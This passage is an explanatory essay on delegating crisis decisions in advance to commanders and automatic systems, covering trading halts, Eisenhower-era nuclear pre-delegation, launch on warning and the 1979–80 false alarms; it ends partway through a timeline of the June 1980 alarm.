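# Delegating crisis decisions to automatic systems in advance: nuclear forces, air defence and financial markets

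## What it means to decide before a crisis

Pre-delegation means authorizing an action before a crisis, so that it can be taken under stated conditions without a further decision from the person who authorized it. Governments have done this with nuclear weapons, navies with missile defences, and exchanges with rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. The usual reason is that a crisis may move faster than the people in charge can confer, and sometimes faster than they can notice.

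How much faster an automatic system acts varies enormously. On 9 April 2025, news of a pause in American tariffs set share index futures swinging, and an automatic rule called Velocity Logic halted trading in them several times, the broker Interactive Brokers reported. The rule belongs to CME Group, which runs the big Chicago futures exchanges. According to Topstep's *What is Velocity Logic*, a guide for futures traders, the rule stops trading for about five seconds when a price crosses a set threshold within milliseconds. Traders can enter or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through.

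A president facing a missile attack has a little longer. The retired American general Jack Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the time to decide may shrink to "mere minutes" under launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. A person could still make that decision, though hurriedly and perhaps badly, whereas no person could halt the futures market in time. The consequences of a mistake differ even more, because a needless trading halt delays trades by a few seconds, while nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

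### Six parts

Any arrangement for delegating a crisis decision in advance has six parts: the person or institution that grants the authority, the trigger, the sensor that detects the trigger, the response, the override (who can stop the response and how long they have to do so), and the duration of the authority.

Velocity Logic is an easy case. The exchange gives the authority. The trigger, as CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes it, is a price move of more than a preset number of ticks (the smallest steps in which a price can change) within a preset time. The sensor is the exchange's own record of trades, which is about as good as a sensor can be because the trades happen inside the exchange's computers. The response is a five-second pause. Staff can override it by intervening in the market by hand, though they have little reason to when the pause is so short. The authority lasts until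 the exchange rewrites the rule.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, describes instructions from the 1950s in which a president authorised generals to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to ask him. Every part of such an instruction is harder to define. The trigger includes a judgement about whether time has run out. The sensor is whatever reports reach the general, in a war that may already have cut communication lines. In principle, authority returns to the president as soon as reliable communication does, but Feaver and Geers expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

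The sixth part, duration, gets the least attention, but *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (Narang, 2019) centres on it. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the physical ability to fire at some point, whatever it does about legal authority, and that states differ in when they do so. British submarines carry all they need to launch, even in peacetime. Narang thinks Pakistan keeps tight central control until a crisis begins and then loosens it sharply. China seems to wait as long as it can, possibly until after a nuclear strike on its own territory. Narang admits that much of this is inference, because states guard these arrangements closely.

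### Subordinates, rules and learning systems

Feaver and Geers use "pre-delegation" only for authority given to lower-level commanders. The same six parts also fit authority given to a machine, but what can go wrong depends greatly on whether a person or a machine receives it.

A subordinate can judge for himself whether the situation is the one the instructions were written for. The same freedom lets him reach a different decision from the one his superior would have made, or act when the conditions haven't been met. Feaver and Geers point out that no technical measure can prevent this. For delegated authority to work after all contact with the president is lost, the commander must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so he can also issue an unauthorised order that looks valid to everyone below him.

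A fixed rule allows no such freedom. Anyone with access to it can work out beforehand what it will do. But it responds only to its trigger, so a halt of the Velocity Logic type will follow either real news or a trader's typing error if it moves the price far enough.

Nobody has written out the rule that a learning system follows, because its behaviour comes from training on data. Such a system may cope with situations its designers never listed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, grant that handing decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, but warn that a system short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp by intuition, and that adversaries could manipulate it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that people may not understand how an opaque machine-learning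 program reaches its output, which is less of a concern with hard-coded rules. In terms of the six parts, the owner of a learning system doesn't fully know its trigger, because testing can cover only a sample of the conditions that would set it off.

Armed forces usually classify these arrangements by what a person still does. A human is "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if the machine can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines both terms. An operator in the loop still makes the final decision. A person on the loop can only override the machine, so their control depends on how much time they have to intervene.

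American policy on autonomous weapons is looser than people often suppose. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input once switched on, even if an operator can override it. The Department of Defense's 2012 text already allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so long as the targets were not people. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, and the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made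 similar commitments. It is less clear what these promises require, because governments share no definition of the terms used, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes.

### When delegation pays

Suppose an organisation has to choose between leaving a decision to its staff and handing it to an automatic system. People may respond too late to a real event (a false negative, in effect), and the system may respond to an event that isn't happening (a false positive). On a simple reckoning, delegation pays when

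a × m × L > f × F

Here a is the yearly chance of the real event, m is the chance that a human would respond too late, and L is the loss from a late response. f is the number of false triggers per year that a human would have stopped, and F is the loss from each. The left side is the average yearly loss from late human responses, and the right side is the average yearly loss from these false triggers. f excludes false alarms that would also have fooled a human, because delegation doesn't add to the loss from them.

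The two examples below use invented figures. The first is a trading firm with a control that cancels all its orders if its software malfunctions, and the second is a state considering automatic nuclear launch.

| | Illustration 1: trading firm | Illustration 2: nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 1/1000 |
| m | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| L | $400m | same as F |
| f | 2 | unknown |
| F | $1m | same as L |
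| Result | $16m against $2m, so delegation pays | pays only if f is below 1 in 2,000 years |

Delegating can be the right choice for the trading firm even if its guesses are far off. It would only break even if there were sixteen false triggers a year instead of two, or if the runaway event happened only once in 160 years. The firm can also check its guess about false triggers, because a few years of operation will show roughly how often the control misfires.

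A nuclear planner can't check from experience how often an automatic system would launch by mistake. If false launches came at random at a steady rate, it would take about 6,000 years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 2,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Engineers can test components and run simulations, but simulations cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

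Setting L equal to F also favours delegation. A false launch starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. A late response means the state fails to retaliate after an attack has already done its damage, which retaliation would not undo. If L is a tenth of F, delegation is justified only if false launches are rarer than one in 20,000 years.

The formula also favours the automatic system by assuming that it never misses a real event. If it misses a share q of them, m should become m − q. A system that misses real events as often as people are late therefore gains nothing, however few false alarms it gives.

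The case for automatic launch looks very weak on these numbers. Its defenders would reply that the calculation leaves out deterrence by treating a as fixed. They would argue that an opponent who knows that retaliation is certain may never attack.

### Deterring an opponent, and frightening one

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of that reply in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but sends an agent who may pay no more than $16,000, and the directors who set that limit can't meet again for months. If the seller knows about the limit and the delay, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, because the agent has no power to offer more.

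A threat of mutual harm is hard to make credible because the threatener has no reason to carry it out once the enemy has attacked, and the enemy can work that out in advance. Schelling's remedy is to leave the threatener as little discretion as possible. Like a trigger in an automatic system, the threat should depend on visible acts rather than intentions, even if that makes the line somewhat arbitrary, because a vague line gives both sides an excuse to pretend that nobody crossed it.

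It also creates a conflict over the override. Someone worried about false alarms wants a person to be able to stop the machine, which lowers f. But Schelling observes that any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment, and an override is a loophole. A state that automates to deter therefore has a motive to remove its best protection against error, or at least to claim that it has. Binding oneself can also misfire when the other side does the same. In Schelling's example of bargaining by post, each party may sign a binding commitment before the other's letter arrives, leaving both stuck.

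Schelling took the idea furthest in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book. He imagined a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a small, known probability of setting off total war. The box's owner tells the enemy that it will keep running until the enemy complies, and that nobody can switch it off. In a footnote, he suggested that making the mechanism more automatic may make the tactic less risky, since the enemy then has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve. The logic is sound if the enemy believes in the box, understands it and can comply in time, but those are demanding conditions.

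Schelling also explained how the same preparations can raise the chance of attack, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation. The version in the 1960 book opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

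Schelling tried to model how such fears could feed on each other until somebody fires, but his first model, with two rational players, did not produce this spiral. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also had some known chance of attacking for no good reason. When both chances were 20 per cent, both players still preferred to hold fire. If either chance went above 50 per cent, both attacked at once. There was no intermediate outcome. As in the inequality above, each player weighed two mistakes, comparing the odds of being attacked with the ratio of the loss from wrongly attacking to the loss from wrongly holding fire.

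The spiral appeared when he added warning systems. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A side that grows more worried will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives the other side good reason to loosen its own criteria, and so on. In the inequality, each side's f is part of the other side's a. Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down or keeps escalating.

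Both sides would usually do better with less sensitive settings, but Schelling saw why they would struggle to agree on them. The settings depend on how long commanders will wait to be sure in a future emergency, which an inspector can't learn by looking at a radar. Delegation that would reassure an opponent is therefore about as hard to prove as delegation that would deter him.

### Four possible drivers

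Four motives could explain why anyone delegates in advance, and each should leave different traces in the record.

Lack of time is the plainest motive. It pushes m towards 1, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, when hundreds of billions of dollars of market value vanished within minutes. If time is the motive, delegation should concentrate where the window is shortest and mistakes do the least harm. Feaver and Geers make this argument for nuclear-armed air defence missiles, which had only moments to be useful. The missiles would have exploded mostly in American and Canadian airspace, which would have put less pressure on the enemy to escalate than a strike on its territory.

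Fear of decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders, is a separate reason to delegate from the need for speed. Leaders who are dead or cut off cannot give orders, however long the crisis lasts. The legal line of succession is slow, and Feaver and Geers judge that communications able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, whereas pre-delegation costs almost nothing. If states delegate for this reason, one would expect them to take authority back as their leaders and communications links become harder to destroy.

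The wish to make a threat credible can be tested more sharply, because a threat works only on someone who has heard of it. Feaver and Geers note that disclosing a little about a system helps deterrence, but too much helps an enemy defeat it. This motive is therefore consistent with some vagueness but not with complete secrecy.

Of the reasons for deciding in advance, distrust of human judgement under stress is the hardest to define. Schelling thought even orderly governments decided imperfectly in a crisis, since the outcome might depend on who happened to be in the room or which study was finished. This supports making decisions early and calmly. It is a weak argument for delegating them to a subordinate officer, who will be under the same stress with less information, and a doubtful one for delegating them to a machine that a person supervises. Shanahan warns that automation bias, the tendency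 to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is worst when people are short of time and under extreme strain.

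## Advance nuclear authority for American commanders, 1957–1968

Harry Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself because he didn't trust the armed forces with it. In July 1948 he told his defence secretary that he would not have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to use them, as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). Within ten years his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was preparing to delegate that decision to generals and admirals.

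The United States then had almost no early warning of an attack and no quick way to get an order from the president to the forces. In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander who saw enemy bombers on his radar, about to strike him, wouldn't use every weapon he had. That April he authorised air defence units to fire nuclear weapons at attacking aircraft under set conditions. His authorisation of 22 May 1957 was much broader, covering attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. A week earlier, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept such authority for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers.

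The new authorisation did not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This took until late 1959, mostly because it was so hard to define what counted as an attack.

### Defining an attack

James Lay, the council's executive secretary, reviewed a draft in August 1958. The draft defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" large enough to pose an immediate and vital threat to the country or to major American forces, but Lay pointed out in his *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. The draft also let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked what would happen if it belonged to a Middle Eastern country. He also noted that commanders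 could defend themselves by striking attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which with long-range weapons might amount to retaliation.

Eisenhower had similar worries. In December 1958 he asked his advisers whether a commander would decide, if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want turned into a major war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, his advisers told him that the revised text barred commanders from pursuing an enemy into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself had been attacked. Separate orders to each commander would cover the other contingencies. Eisenhower kept the letter to study instead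 of approving it immediately.

Dulles objected because he expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded with secrecy, as Burr (2001) describes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody.

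### What a commander had to establish first

The commanders given advance nuclear authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. Under the 1957 authorisation, this authority could pass no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, and Eisenhower wanted to approve any such delegation himself.

The State Department's historians published the order to Strategic Air Command, with large cuts, as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It allowed the commander to retaliate only if a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", he had authenticated the attack by procedures that the president had approved, and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. He had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority through "accident or misinformation", and the authority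 lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor.

The order to Atlantic Command required the commander to identify every possible communications link in advance and try them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if he had established that communication was impossible, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Censors removed much of the surrounding text, so he may have needed other evidence as well. As released, though, the order treats a loss of contact with Washington as a sign that the city has been destroyed, when a sufficiently thorough communications failure would have the same effect. As a partial remedy, the commander was to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Ballistic missiles, which were then entering service, could not be recalled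 after launch.

Commanders had much more freedom to shoot down bombers than to retaliate. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to John F. Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, set out the difference in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a memorandum for Johnson. The instructions covered four emergencies:

| Emergency | Permitted targets | Contact with the president |
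|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | Could be skipped if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | Could be skipped on the same ground |
| Nuclear attack on the US | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack | Every effort required |
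| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort that did not endanger the command |

Bundy traced the distinction to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was a much less serious decision when it would hit only military forces. Air defence missiles also had the least time to wait for permission, as Feaver and Geers point out. Still, war plans provided for the widespread use of thousands of air defence weapons against Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). (The Archive is a research institute in Washington that obtained most of the documents behind this history.)

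The authority in the last row of the table did not depend on the enemy using nuclear weapons first. Burr notes that the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional ones. The safeguard was that the enemy had to be attacking a major force "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (National Security Archive, 2001), but a commander under fire would have had to judge that intention himself.

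Authority may not have stayed as high up as Eisenhower wanted. In 1977 Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned commanders on field trips for the White House and the Pentagon, told reporters about a major he had met at Kunsan, South Korea, in 1960 (*Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past). The major had twelve aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them to attack. This is one man's recollection of what another man believed, but it shows how an officer far down the chain of command might come to think that an emergency would give him the right to act.

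### The argument inside the government

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations. According to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020), they were meant to ensure that the United States "could not be caught by surprise". The main argument for them was that if only the president could order retaliation, an enemy might escape it by killing him or cutting his telephone lines.

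Bundy warned Kennedy that same month that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions unchanged, and they remained in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces this sequence, but the documents don't explain why McNamara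 recommended approval.

One possible reason is that, without written instructions, a commander who was losing his forces and could not reach Washington would have had to improvise. In a later commentary for the National Security Archive, Burr argues that presidents issued them partly to limit such a war, since the instructions forbade an automatic attack on the Soviet Union over fighting elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the limits, but they could work only if Moscow also kept the war limited, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of limited war.

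Deterrence explains less, because these instructions were among the most closely held secrets of the Cold War, and a government that wanted to advertise certain retaliation would hardly have hidden them. Moscow may have suspected that they existed. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater talked about pre-delegation during the 1964 election, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but he never corrected the record. Ellsberg spoke about the authority publicly in 1977 and the historian David Rosenberg wrote about it in 1983, but the government released almost no documents on it until the late 1990s.

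### Furtherance

By March 1964 the instructions were code-named "Furtherance". On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers asked him to change them. The defence secretary, Clark Clifford, explained that the instructions applied if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), he said they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked.

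Clifford proposed three changes. Commanders could respond against either country instead of both, and could limit their response, because an attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of the nuclear weapons the existing plan called for. They would also receive a second document, a summary of American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

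Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." The notes record no further explanation from him, but Clifford had just said that if a stray Soviet missile killed the president, the surviving commanders had orders to launch everything at the Soviet Union and at China, even though China would have done nothing. The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, probably arrived too late for the discussion, judging by the White House diary entries cited in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* (1968).

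Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with the earlier texts. The order to Strategic Air Command had permitted retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible", and Bundy's 1964 summary named only the Soviet Union. These papers cast doubt on Knight-Boyle's claim that the full response was automatic throughout the period from 1957 to 1968. Officials may have made the orders less flexible after 1964, since they exchanged papers about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967, most of which are still secret or heavily censored. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, suggests a more mundane cause. The first unified American war plan, drawn up in 1960, targeted both China and the Soviet Union by default. Later versions let a president spare individual countries, but apparently nobody had told the commanders that they could do so in his absence.

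Whichever explanation is right, the orders as Clifford described them left a general very little to decide. He had to know that the country was under attack and that the president was dead or missing. The response was the same whoever had attacked, whatever weapons they had used, and whether or not they had meant to. A machine given the same two facts would have done the same thing. Unlike a machine, the general could have hesitated or refused, but that would have meant disobeying, and Eisenhower had chosen to trust his top commanders because he was confident that they would follow their instructions. Putting a person in charge of the response was therefore no protection against a bad rule if he followed it faithfully.

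The 1968 revision again let commanders decide which country to strike and how hard, but they could no longer answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. A commander now had to work out who was responsible for an attack and whether it was deliberate, perhaps with his communications wrecked. He could choose a limited response only if someone had already planned one, and the documents don't define "limited response". Richard Nixon was soon asking why the main war plan offered so few alternatives to enormous strikes, but he did not issue a directive to develop them until January 1974.

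### How the practice ended

Presidents appear to have withdrawn advance authority over the following decades, but the evidence is incomplete. Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance papers to Nixon's, and Burr could not establish whether Nixon kept or altered the policy. Ellsberg had heard second-hand that Nixon renewed the authority with modifications. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution indicates that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s.

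The last formal advance authority seems to have ended in 1992. Until then, Knight-Boyle reports, the head of North American air defence was allowed to use low-yield nuclear weapons over American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews were physically able to launch their missiles without contact with national leaders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing coded control devices for them, but this does not show whether the crews had permission to do so.

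Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". She adds that faster forces, better communications and early warning made it possible to return the decision to the president. This would make sense if fear of decapitation was the motive for delegating it. But warning satellites and radars were in place long before 1992, so the end of the Cold War may have mattered at least as much.

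In 2024 the Pentagon reaffirmed that the president remains the sole authority for nuclear use. That doesn't rule out some surviving advance authority, because Eisenhower treated the two as compatible. His 1956 policy reserved nuclear decisions to the president and, in the next sentence, provided for authorisation in advance. When a declassification panel released his instructions in 2001, it withheld some passages, apparently because the Defense Department objected that they related to war plans still in effect.

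## Launch on warning

Better early warning helped presidents take nuclear authority back from their commanders, but it also gave them a new decision that they would have only minutes to make. If sensors indicate that missiles are on the way, a president can fire American missiles before the attack lands, or wait and retaliate with whatever survives.

The pressure to fire early comes mainly from missiles in silos. A submarine can hide at sea, and a bomber can take off and turn back if the alarm proves false. A silo can't move, and the enemy knows where it is. Once enemy warheads are accurate enough to destroy silos, any missiles still inside when the warheads arrive may be destroyed. American officials began to worry seriously about this around 1970, when they feared that the SS-9, a large Soviet missile, would soon carry several separately aimed warheads. Analysts at the aerospace company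 McDonnell Douglas argued that Soviet accuracy would be "unimportant" if the silos were already empty, according to the National Security Archive's documentary history of launch on warning (2019).

### From detection to the last order

A Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. From the early 1970s, American satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhausts could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An older set of radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, could give about 15 minutes.

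The deadline for an order depended on how quickly American missiles could get clear of their silos. In 1975 analysts at RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. Counting back from impact gives a rough timetable:

| Minutes after Soviet launch | Event |
|---|---|
| First few | Satellites detect the exhaust plumes, and duty officers start to confer |
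| About 15 | Early-warning radars pick up the missiles |
| About 23 | Last moment for the president's order |
| About 30 | First warheads arrive |

On these figures, a president would have about eight minutes to decide after the radars confirmed the satellites' report, minus the time his staff took to reach him and explain it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes.

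These margins depended on the speed of the launch crews. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed four minutes to transmit and decode an order and another 11 for crews to carry it out. That would have moved the deadline to minute 15, just as radar data began to arrive. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told the Archive that the crews needed three minutes at most. Faster crews made launch on warning practical, but they also gave a president time to wait for data from a second kind of sensor before ordering a launch.

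Submarine-launched missiles left far less time, because radars built to spot missiles fired from near the American coast gave only three to seven minutes' warning. If Minuteman needed seven minutes to get clear, a president would have had to decide at once or would already have been too late. Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s weren't accurate enough to destroy silos, but they could hit Washington and the command posts. They might also have exploded above the silo fields to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching until the ICBMs arrived, a tactic American planners called "pindown".

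A 1981 Pentagon study allowed 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile leaving the water and attacks on the command network. It found no combination of systems and procedures that could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. Launch on warning therefore worked best against an attack by ICBMs alone, and a Soviet planner who understood this had good reason to use submarines as well.

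On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, about a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile.

### What planners settle beforehand

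Planners prepare most of a nuclear launch long before any alarm. They choose the targets, assign missiles to them and group the strikes into options for a president to choose from. They also keep the missiles ready. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that the first complex of twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, would need only thirty seconds to launch.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a set procedure with three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. If they see a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to help the forces survive. The president joins only at the last level, the missile attack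 conference. No missile attack conference had taken place by the time of the report.

Strategic Air Command also required its duty officer to send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft on any indication of a missile attack, without waiting for a conference. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice because aircraft have very little time to escape, and because many more steps, all under senior control, were needed between starting an engine and attacking a target.

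Set procedures covered the steps that people could reverse, but the president still had to decide whether to fire missiles, which was irreversible, and which option to use. Ronald Reagan made a similar distinction in his directive on nuclear war planning. He wanted the bombers ready to take off on warning, since they could turn back, but he ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

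A step that one side can reverse may still frighten the other. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Schelling's spiral could begin this way even if neither side planned an attack.

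### The argument over keeping the option

Officials doubted launch on warning before they had the means to carry it out. In July 1960 planners at the National Security Council thought it "questionable" whether the United States would ever fire missiles it could not recall if its only evidence of an attack was a report from a warning system. That October a new radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon.

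Robert McNamara seems to have held conflicting views on launch on warning. In 1961 he assured a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch many of the missiles. But a witness remembered him furiously telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead.

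Once the satellites entered service, the military rehearsed launch on warning before it was official policy. Blair recalled rehearsing it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974. In 1970, the arms negotiator Paul Nitze had called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had said he hoped no administration would adopt it. The main war plan included it as an option from 1 October 1979, at first only for Minuteman missiles. Planners added bombers and submarines during the 1980s.

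Its supporters justified it mainly as a deterrent. Harold Brown, who later backed the option as Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on clear warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, thought it would also give a president an alternative to absorbing the attack and replying with what remained. In 1975 Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted Moscow to be unsure whether the United States had such a policy. One would expect this partial disclosure if the motive was deterrence, and it contrasts with the close secrecy around Furtherance. Officials were still wary of advertising too much. The Air Force once planned to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled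 the test.

Odom made the most damaging criticisms in a memorandum in the autumn of 1979. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American ICBMs were under attack. If he was right, a president who relied on them would risk starting a war by mistake. He also objected that the new option would send Minutemen mostly against "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military sites, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike.

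A 1978 Pentagon study had raised a different problem. According to the study, a president could decide within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do ..." The study also noted that the option would be dependable only if authority could pass quickly to someone else when communications with the president failed. A policy meant to preserve the president's choice could therefore lead back to pre-delegation.

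The deterrence argument has some merit, because a Soviet planner could not count on destroying the missiles in their silos. But warning satellites and quick-firing missiles create that uncertainty whether or not a president intends to launch on warning. The RAND analysts came close to this position in 1975. They wanted the capability for its deterrent value, opposed declaring it as policy, and did not think the survival of the ICBMs important enough to justify relying on it. Someone who shared Brown's view could answer that an unrehearsed launch would probably fail with so few minutes available. But rehearsal has a drawback too, since Blair remembered "the whole force and command system" as geared to that timing.

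George W. Bush and Barack Obama both disliked the posture, but neither changed it, the National Security Archive reported in 2019. As a candidate in 2000, Bush called quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", but Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, pointed out that since 1996 Congress had barred the executive from taking missiles off alert on its own. Obama called for nuclear planning to rely less on launch under attack.

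### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Most alarms were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Satellites detect rockets by their heat, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce a similar signal.

Only four events led to a threat assessment conference between January 1979 and June 1980. Three of the conferences resulted from false information. The other followed a Soviet exercise in March 1980 in which forces fired real missiles. The projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

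On 9 November 1979, screens at the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and the other main command posts showed what appeared to be a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

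The attack was a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent to the live display. Officers realised this because the satellites and radars had detected no missile launches. A review board then spent four months testing the system (NORAD, 1980), but the commander later acknowledged that they could not reproduce the exact failure.

This alarm was unusually convincing because the data were designed to look like a real attack. It also appeared at several command posts, so operators could not dismiss it as a local glitch (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

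The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less coherent. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the sequence from documents that don't entirely agree:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2.27 | Its duty officer orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
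| 2.31 | The display at Strategic Air Command shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
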